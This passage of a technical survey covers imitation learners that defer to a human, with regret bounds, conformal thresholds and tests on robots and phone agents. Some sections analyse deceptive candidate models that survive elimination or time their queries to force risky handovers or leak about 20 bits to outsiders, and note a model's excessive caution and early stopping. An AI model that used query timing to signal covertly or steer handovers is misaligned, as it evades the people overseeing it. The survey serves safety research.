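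Sometimes no candidate is best. If the clerk approves half of all invoices and the candidates predict 40% and 60%, each answer shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction. After about 2,100 queries on average, the odds reach $10^8$ to one and the imitator permanently drops one candidate by chance. A critic of Cohen's proposal pointed out that an honest candidate may be wrong about one of the clerk's quirks while several deceptive ones are right about it. If that quirk matters a lot for a few months, the imitator drops the honest candidate, and the deceptive ones can then err together.

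### What survives when every candidate is wrong

Hedge's regret bound needs no true candidate, but it needs the clerk to review every request. For imitators trained on recorded episodes, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how much worse than the best candidate the result can be. They measure the gap between two distributions over whole episodes by the squared Hellinger distance, $D^2(P,Q)=\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$, and look for guarantees of the form

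$$D^2(\text{imitator},\text{clerk})\;\lesssim\; C\cdot\min_{\pi}D^2(\pi,\text{clerk})+\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. With the usual logarithmic loss, $C$ grows with the length of the episode.

To see why, suppose each episode has 100 requests. A good candidate matches the clerk except in one episode in 10,000, when an auditor visits and the candidate gives each of the clerk's decisions a probability of only 1%. A bad candidate gives the clerk's first decision in every episode a probability of 96% and matches the clerk on every other decision. The bad candidate therefore departs from the clerk in 4% of episodes, 400 times as often as the good one. But the good candidate's average loss per episode is $10^{-4}\times100\times\ln100\approx0.046$, and the bad candidate's is only $-\ln0.96\approx0.041$, so training on a large record selects the bad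 one.

The ρ-estimator limits how much any one episode can count, which reduces $C$ to a constant. It requires comparing every pair of candidates on complete episodes, which is impractical for a large class. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, $C$ is at least proportional to episode length in the worst case, although their example involves an extremely small mismatch. If the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.0001, a constant near 1 allows an extra cost of about 1% of the maximum per episode, and $C=100$ allows about 10%. For a single deployment of a million requests, a bound that grows with episode length in this way is useless.

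Queries don't always help. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs classes that exclude the demonstrator but contain a policy that earns as much reward. To find a nearly optimal policy, any algorithm needs queries or simulator calls in proportion to the size of the class. For a million candidates, that is on the order of a million, whereas many bounds that assume realizability grow only with the logarithm of the class size.

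Abstention helps if the best candidate policy rarely differs from the human. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that moves from one environment to another. Its developers have data on the situations the demonstrator met in both environments, but on the demonstrator's decisions only in the first. The imitator follows one policy and stops as soon as any of a small committee of other policies disagrees. Let $\Delta$ be the chance that the best candidate differs from the demonstrator at least once in an episode. With unlimited data, the stopping rate in the first environment and the extra loss before stopping in the second, as a share of the maximum, are both at most about $5.7\sqrt\Delta+4\Delta$. This bound is about 6% when $\Delta$ is 0.01%, but about 60% when $\Delta$ is 1%.

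### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, weakens realizability by requiring only a partial description of the world to be true. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from the set every time. For example, a hypothesis might describe how banks process payments and leave the behaviour of suppliers almost entirely open.

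The learner then competes with the best result that the true hypothesis $h$ guarantees. If $r_t$ is the reward on request $t$,

$$R_T=T\max_a\min_{P\in h(a)}\mathbb E_P[r]-\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr].$$

Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, paying early earns between 0.3 and 0.9 on average and paying on time earns between 0.5 and 0.6. The guaranteed values are 0.3 and 0.5, so the learner must average about 0.5. Its regret is measured against 0.5 even if paying early would in fact have earned 0.9. But if a more precise hypothesis in the class is also true, the learner must match the value guaranteed by that hypothesis.

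Kosoy proved bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for a linear version of this problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved them and covered environments with finitely many situations that restart, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, gave an efficient learner for a linear case. A simpler version of it works as follows:

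1. Keep a region that contains the average outcomes seen so far.
2. Choose the action whose worst outcome within the region is best. If the region contains no outcome for some action, try that action instead.
3. Repeat the action $n$ times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

The regret is of order $n+T/\sqrt n$. For a million requests, the best $n$ is 10,000, which gives a regret of about 20,000. The full algorithm reduces this to about 1,000. Both figures ignore other factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slight generalizations are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for them probably doesn't exist.

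These theorems concern reward rather than imitation, so to use them an office would need a reward it can calculate from what it observes. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) is closer to the clerk's case. In its setting, a hypothesis may allow both approval and refusal, and so may the learner's prediction. A prediction is wrong if it leaves out the actual decision or includes one the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypothesis class, the optimal bound on mistakes over $T$ requests is constant, of order $\sqrt T$ or as high as $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

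*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for small problems in which the situation never changes. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents.

### Too weak to model its user

Kosoy has also pointed out that a guarantee based on realizability doesn't apply to a system that can't represent its user accurately. Such a system might already be able to cause catastrophic damage yet be unable to understand why its user would object.

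Kosoy therefore proposed a second requirement, which should hold even when the user is outside the class. For any later event, if an ideal policy takes over when it happens, running the AI until then should give an expected result at least as good as following a safe baseline, such as leaving everything to the clerk. Without the ideal policy in the definition, an AI could pass by doing no damage now while ruining what a better system could achieve later.

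One reason to think this possible is that an AI can test its predictions without any prior. If it correctly predicts the clerk's answers to 4,603 randomly drawn questions, its error rate on such questions is below 0.1% with 99% confidence, whatever rule the clerk follows. The test doesn't cover questions an adversary picks. Kosoy also saw a more basic difficulty: no number of tests can prove a person wouldn't change an answer after hearing a good rebuttal.

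### Clerks who change, disagree or give in

A clerk who learns from the imitator's behaviour is especially hard to model. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may lie outside that class, so at least one player's assumption may be false. The same could happen to an imitator and a clerk who adapt to each other.

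Even one simple change in the clerk's behaviour weakens the guarantees. Suppose the clerk follows one cut-off until some request and a different one afterwards. With every pair of cut-offs and every moment of change allowed, the million candidates become about $10^{18}$, and halving's limit rises from 19 errors to 59. The effect is much worse for an imitator that must never err. On practically every request, some surviving candidate has the change at exactly that moment and gives a different answer from the rest, so the imitator has to query nearly every time. Methods that track a shifting demonstrator must therefore accept some errors.

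Several clerks may also share the work. Suppose a strict clerk answers 60% of queries and refuses a certain kind of invoice, while a lenient clerk answers the rest and approves that kind. Together, their answers look like those of one person who approves such invoices 40% of the time. The imitator will learn to approve 40% of them at random, which neither clerk would do.

Random slips are easier to handle when the imitator can query in the situations it reaches itself. Sriraman and colleagues show that it doesn't need to know how often the clerk slips, provided the intended rule is deterministic. If the clerk slips with probability $\eta$, and a slip produces no particular action with probability above $\rho$, the number of episodes needed is of order

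$$\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta(1+\rho))^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. With a million candidates, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and slips on 20% of requests, split evenly between approving and refusing, this is about 2,800 episodes. If all slips go the same way, $\rho$ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite once the clerk slips half the time.

Unlike random errors, errors caused by manipulation can be concentrated in the cases the manipulator chooses. A clerk who errs on 1% of requests overall may err every time a particular fraudster phones. If the fraudster has bribed the clerk, the clerk will make the payment with probability 1, so no guarantee that only compares the AI with the clerk can rule the payment out. Deferring to the clerk can make matters worse, because the AI then sends the most doubtful invoices to the person who has been bribed.

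### Suppliers who can tell who decided

The theorem showing that unlikely events stay unlikely also assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness: neither the suppliers nor the clerk reacts to who made a decision. The proof compares the probability of a whole history under the imitator with its probability under the clerk. In a fair environment, the probabilities of the suppliers' reactions cancel, and only the factors $1+\theta$ remain.

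Suppose a forger would risk sending a fake invoice to a human clerk one time in a million, but would send one 50% of the time after learning that software makes the decisions. The clerk approves 1% of these forgeries, and the imitator copies the clerk perfectly without querying. The chance of a fraudulent payment rises from one in 100 million to one in 200, although the ratio of the imitator's probability to the clerk's is exactly 1 for every action.

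Without fairness, the imitator would still learn what the clerk would do in each situation, but it could face situations far more dangerous than those the clerk would have met. A clerk can be unfair, for example, by checking invoices less carefully after seeing the imitator approve similar ones.

### Asking at the wrong moment

Querying the human protects the office only if it is safe to ask. A critic of Cohen's proposal objected that a deceptive candidate model can influence when the imitator asks, since it only has to disagree with the other candidates. Such a model could make a self-driving car hand control to its passenger during an emergency manoeuvre.

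Cohen replied that the imitator learns what people do when they take over. If a person would crash after a sudden handover, accurate candidates predict the crash, and the imitator would crash the car whether or not it asked, so forcing a query gives the deceptive candidate no advantage. The critic answered that the person would then have to stay as attentive as a driver forever, because someone sipping a drink may crash in a situation they would have handled if they were already driving. Cohen suggested warning the demonstrator a few steps before a likely query, but this would cause false alarms and works only if the imitator can foresee the disagreement.

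The critic also worried that the timing of queries could carry messages to the outside world. Which of a million requests triggers a query can convey about 20 bits. Cohen thought this was a minor danger because each deceptive candidate can force only one query before the imitator discards it. Cohen proposed adding random queries with probability one in a million per step. Over the office's million requests, that would add about one query, which wouldn't hide much.

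### When everyone asks at once

Cohen considered the imitator's continuing need to query a human a minor drawback, partly because one person could answer queries from many copies. But copies with the same training are uncertain about the same things. If a new tax form makes 1,000 of them query at once and the clerk needs a minute for each, the last answer arrives after almost 17 hours.

Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes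 cars that stopped where they were or pulled over. Waymo suspended its service until the next evening. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can proceed "more decisively".

The theorems assume that the human always answers before the AI's next step. Goel and colleagues acknowledge making the same assumption, since their demonstrator can take over at any time without penalty. In one of their video-game tests, handing over control late led to worse results than never handing it over.

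If a decision can't wait, the imitator needs a default action, such as stopping the car. Let $q$ be the chance that no answer arrives in time. While the true candidate is in the set, the probability of the default action $a$ is then at most

$$(1+\theta)\,d(a)+\theta q,$$

where $d(a)$ is the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. The second term remains even if the demonstrator would never take that action. With $\theta=0.01$ and $q=0.1$, it allows 1,000 such actions in a million steps, and in a blackout both numbers rise together.

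## Tests on robots and language models

Nobody can run Cohen and colleagues' deferring imitator exactly with large neural networks as its candidate models, so builders of robots and language-model agents use rougher signals to decide when their systems should ask for help.

### Ensembles and predicted risk

The early systems extended DAgger, which collects the demonstrator's answers in situations the imitator reaches. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), used a learned safety policy to hand control to the demonstrator when it was unsafe for the imitator to drive. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trained several networks and used the spread of their proposed actions as a measure of doubt. The imitator acted only if the spread was small and the average proposal was close to the demonstrator's action.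 According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the second test needs an action from the demonstrator at every step, so the method saves the demonstrator no work.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, kept the ensemble but replaced the second test with a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will fail its task. The user sets a budget for help requests, such as one per hundred steps, and the method uses this budget and the robot's past scores to set the thresholds. On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 trials alone and in 20 of 20 with help. A robot trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 24 of 100 alone and in 17 of 20 with help. When only ensemble disagreement triggered help, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and when only predicted risk did, it succeeded in 12 of 20. No theorem covers these thresholds, and 20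 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

### Calibrating a threshold

Conformal prediction turns a rough signal into one with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a model has given probabilities for 19 past requests, and the office knows what the clerk decided on each. To cover the clerk's decision at least 90% of the time, the office does the following:

1. Score each past request as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the clerk's actual decision.
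2. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest. Say it is 0.7.
3. On a new request, keep every decision with a probability of at least 0.3, since its score would be at most 0.7.
4. If exactly one decision remains, take it. Otherwise, query the clerk.

If the model gives approval a probability of 90%, only approval remains, so the imitator approves. If it gives 60%, both decisions remain, so the imitator asks. In general, with $N$ past cases and a permitted error rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil(N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$.

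The proof assumes only that the old and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 18 with probability at least 18/20. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model leads to more queries.

This average guarantee is much weaker than a worst-case one. Over a million requests, a 10% error rate permits 100,000 errors, while halving makes at most 19. If 8% of requests come from new suppliers, the imitator may confidently misjudge all of them and still meet its target. The guarantee no longer holds if a fraudster keeps repeating one such request, because the new requests are not exchangeable with the old ones.

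### Which bowl?

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. Suppose a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model writes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If more than one option passes the conformal threshold, a person chooses among them.

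They calibrated on 400 examples. An unlucky set could make the threshold too lax, so they aimed above the rate they wanted to guarantee. Guaranteeing 85% with 99% confidence requires aiming for about 89%.

In a kitchen, with a target of 85% planning success, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it chose correctly 62% of the time. An uncalibrated rule with the same planning success asked for help in 81% of trials. The robot completed only 76% of tasks, since the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the arm's ability to carry it out. In a test without the physical robot, with GPT-3.5 as the planner, the system again chose the right plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of trials.

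Tasks with several steps need a different calibration. If each of three steps has a 25% chance of failure, the chance that the whole task fails could be as high as 75%. Ren and colleagues instead score each calibration task by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. Until the first failure, the robot takes only right actions, so it meets the same kinds of situation as in the calibration data, which is how the method avoids compounding error. The target was to plan the whole task correctly 75% of the time, and the robot did so in 76% of 50 trials of sorting toy food. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, and the guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly.

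### When the demonstrator changes strategy

A threshold fixed before deployment can become wrong if the demonstrator starts to act differently. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, let the threshold move. Their robot, which chooses continuous movements, puts an interval around each proposed movement and asks for help when the interval is too wide. After the demonstrator acts at step $t$, the width $q_t$ changes to

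$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}(\text{err}_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the demonstrator's movement fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, $\gamma$ is a step size and $p_t$ is the probability of seeing the demonstrator's movement. With $\alpha=0.1$, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles only when about one movement in ten falls outside. Dividing by $p_t$ compensates for steps when the demonstrator doesn't act.

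The theorem guarantees that the long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of situations, exchangeable or not. If scores lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.01$ and the robot sees a fifth of the demonstrator's movements, the gap between the miss rate and $\alpha$ after $T$ steps is at most $105/T$. Over a million steps, this bound is about 0.01 percentage points. Over 100 steps, the longest a simulated task could last, the bound exceeds 1 and so allows any miss rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot deployments are finite.

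The compensation also fails if the demonstrator is more likely to step in when the interval has missed, and people tend to step in when they see a mistake. Even meeting the target miss rate exactly wouldn't limit the harm from unassisted movements. A robot could meet a 10% target with an interval that covers everything nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. The theorem also doesn't determine how wide an interval must be before the robot requests help, and Zhao and colleagues tuned that threshold by hand.

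In simulation, a robot moved a cup to the place its demonstrator preferred. When that preference changed after five rounds, the share of steps on which the demonstrator acted rose at once from about 20% to about 60%, compared with only about 30% under EnsembleDAgger. The two methods performed about equally when the demonstrator didn't change, whether or not the robot's starting position did. A real robot arm wiping a whiteboard also requested more help when its demonstrator switched from straight strokes to zigzags, and it learned a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger.

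Long-run coverage is closely related to regret. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) defines a loss for which any learner with sublinear regret reaches the target coverage, even against an adversary. Coverage therefore has the same weakness as regret, since an adversary can still choose when the misses happen. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee for adversarial data when the learner receives the right answer only with a fixed probability, much as an office might send randomly chosen requests to the clerk.

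### Certifying whole tasks

A user mostly cares how often tasks fail. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, certify that rate directly. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They add a small network that predicts how far each proposed movement is from the one a helper would choose, and the robot asks when the prediction exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold as follows:

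1. List $K$ possible thresholds.
2. For each one, run the robot and its helper on $N$ complete tasks and count the failures.
3. Calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly the permitted rate $\varepsilon$.
4. Certify the threshold if that probability is at most $\delta/K$.
5. Use the certified threshold that led to the fewest requests.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified threshold keeps the failure rate at or below $\varepsilon$. For example, with ten thresholds, 200 tasks, $\varepsilon=20\%$ and $\delta=10\%$, a threshold is certified if it leads to at most 26 failures, or 13%.

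The calibration runs include the consequences of the robot's own errors and any mistakes by the helper. But the method needs tasks that restart, and new tasks must come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. The robot also stores the helper's corrections and consults them later. This changes its behaviour, so each update to the stored corrections requires new calibration runs.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on four sets of simulated tasks, with another trained network as the helper. The models met the target success rate in 11 of 12 cases and missed it by 1.1 percentage points in the other. With a model called π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, but the helper made 49% of the decisions. On the longest tasks, the helper made 66% of the decisions and the robot succeeded only 43% of the time, which met the target of 40%.

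*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration on data from a safe policy to limit how far a new policy may depart from it. A KL penalty addresses the same problem in reward training. The guarantee doesn't depend on choosing the right model class.

### Agents that operate phones and other software

A phone agent can send money or share a private photo with one tap. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, add a second model that gives each proposed action a risk score. The agent carries out actions that score below a threshold. For the others, a third model recommends stopping, reconsidering or asking the user. The threshold is the highest one that satisfies

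$$\frac{\text{harmful calibration actions let through}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

With 1,075 labelled actions and $\alpha=5\%$, the check may let through up to 52 harmful ones. If new actions are exchangeable with these, the expected share of proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed is at most 5%. The proposed actions include blocked ones, so $\alpha$ does not limit the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, although Feng and colleagues describe it that way. With $\alpha=1\%$, if the check let through a tenth of all actions, up to 10% of those could be harmful.

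They tested it on 150 tasks that invite harm, from malicious requests to misleading pop-ups:

| Agent | Harm rate | Goal achievement |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 4.4% | 80% |
| AutoGLM, no added check | 3.6% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 38% |
| Gemini-3 | 0.8% | 43% |

Goal achievement here measures whether the agent intervened correctly over a task. Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low harm rate to extreme caution or stopping early. CORA's rate of unnecessary interventions on ordinary tasks was only 0.4%, but it flagged 54% of safe cases on another benchmark, MobileRisk. The theorem doesn't cover the results in the table, because people wrote the test tasks separately from the calibration data. Both GPT-5 and Gemini-3 now have successors.

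Small risks per action also add up over a long run. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore calibrates on complete runs, treating each as one case, and its rule can send a case to a human. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) decides at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one. It calibrates only its average confidence and states that this gives no bound for any particular deployment.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) comes closer to what a single office needs because it bounds the error rate among the answers that a language model releases in one deployment. The bound holds at every moment, so the office can check it at any time. Its proof, like the proof that the deferring imitator seldom loses its true candidate, relies on a quantity that doesn't rise on average. But the bound still doesn't limit how much harm the errors do.

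For stronger models, the evidence comes from benchmarks without guarantees. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking a human. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool-use failures fell from 50 to 17 when it could ask. In 14 of those 17, it used a tool incorrectly, whereas without the option to ask it had more often failed to finish. Claude Opus 4.6's failures fell less, from 40 to 30.

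### Asking too late

An agent may not notice that it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which a player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept running.

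The agent could ask a stronger agent to move for it whenever its own action probabilities indicated uncertainty. This improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better, probably because some requests came early enough for the stronger agent to steer it to the coin. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did about as well as random asking.

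The researchers then trained rules for asking on the test levels themselves, to see what good timing would look like. With a rule that used the screen, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With a rule that used only the agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. The agent apparently never learned to represent the coin, since it could earn every reward in training by running right.

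*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask a helper, using 19 environments that included mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agent had no contact with the helper before the test. To choose a threshold for asking, the researchers ran a simulation in which the agent took the helper's role and a deliberately undertrained copy took the agent's. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Better threshold selection would have gained little in most environments, but a rule trained with access to the test environment and the helper did much better in ten of them, so the main limitation was the simplicity of the rules.

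### Substitutes for what nobody can compute

The distance check of Plaut and colleagues needs a measure under which similar situations have similar safe actions. Practical systems use distances between a network's internal features instead, and nothing certifies that these have the required property. In CoinRun, the features left out the one object that mattered. Liu and colleagues compared several signals on the same robot tasks with π0-FAST:

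| Signal for asking | Decisions made by the helper | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.8% |
| Random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Distance between camera images | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| Spread of the model's action probabilities | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Learned prediction of the gap from the helper's action | 49.0% | 72.0% |

The learned signal did best, but its network had trained on demonstrated actions for comparison. The CoinRun agents had no such examples, which may be why asking at random was so hard to beat there.

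No useful bound on the Littlestone dimension of a large network is known, so nobody can calculate how many errors remain possible. Liu et al. and Feng et al. instead count failures on calibration data. This worked well when new cases resembled the calibration data, but it limits the failure rate rather than the total number of failures, so past failures never reduce the number still allowed.

Ensembles replace the posterior, with mixed results. They helped in the ring and peg task, but responded little when the demonstrator's preference changed, because every member had learned the old preference. Consensus sampling needs only output probabilities, and the Mixtral experiment used an ordinary language model instead of one that defers. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) replaces the exact posterior with a learned estimate of whether an agent will succeed, and proves that the excess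 cost depends on how well calibrated that estimate is. This method fails mainly when the estimate is confident but wrong, an error that an ensemble can't detect either if all its members share it.
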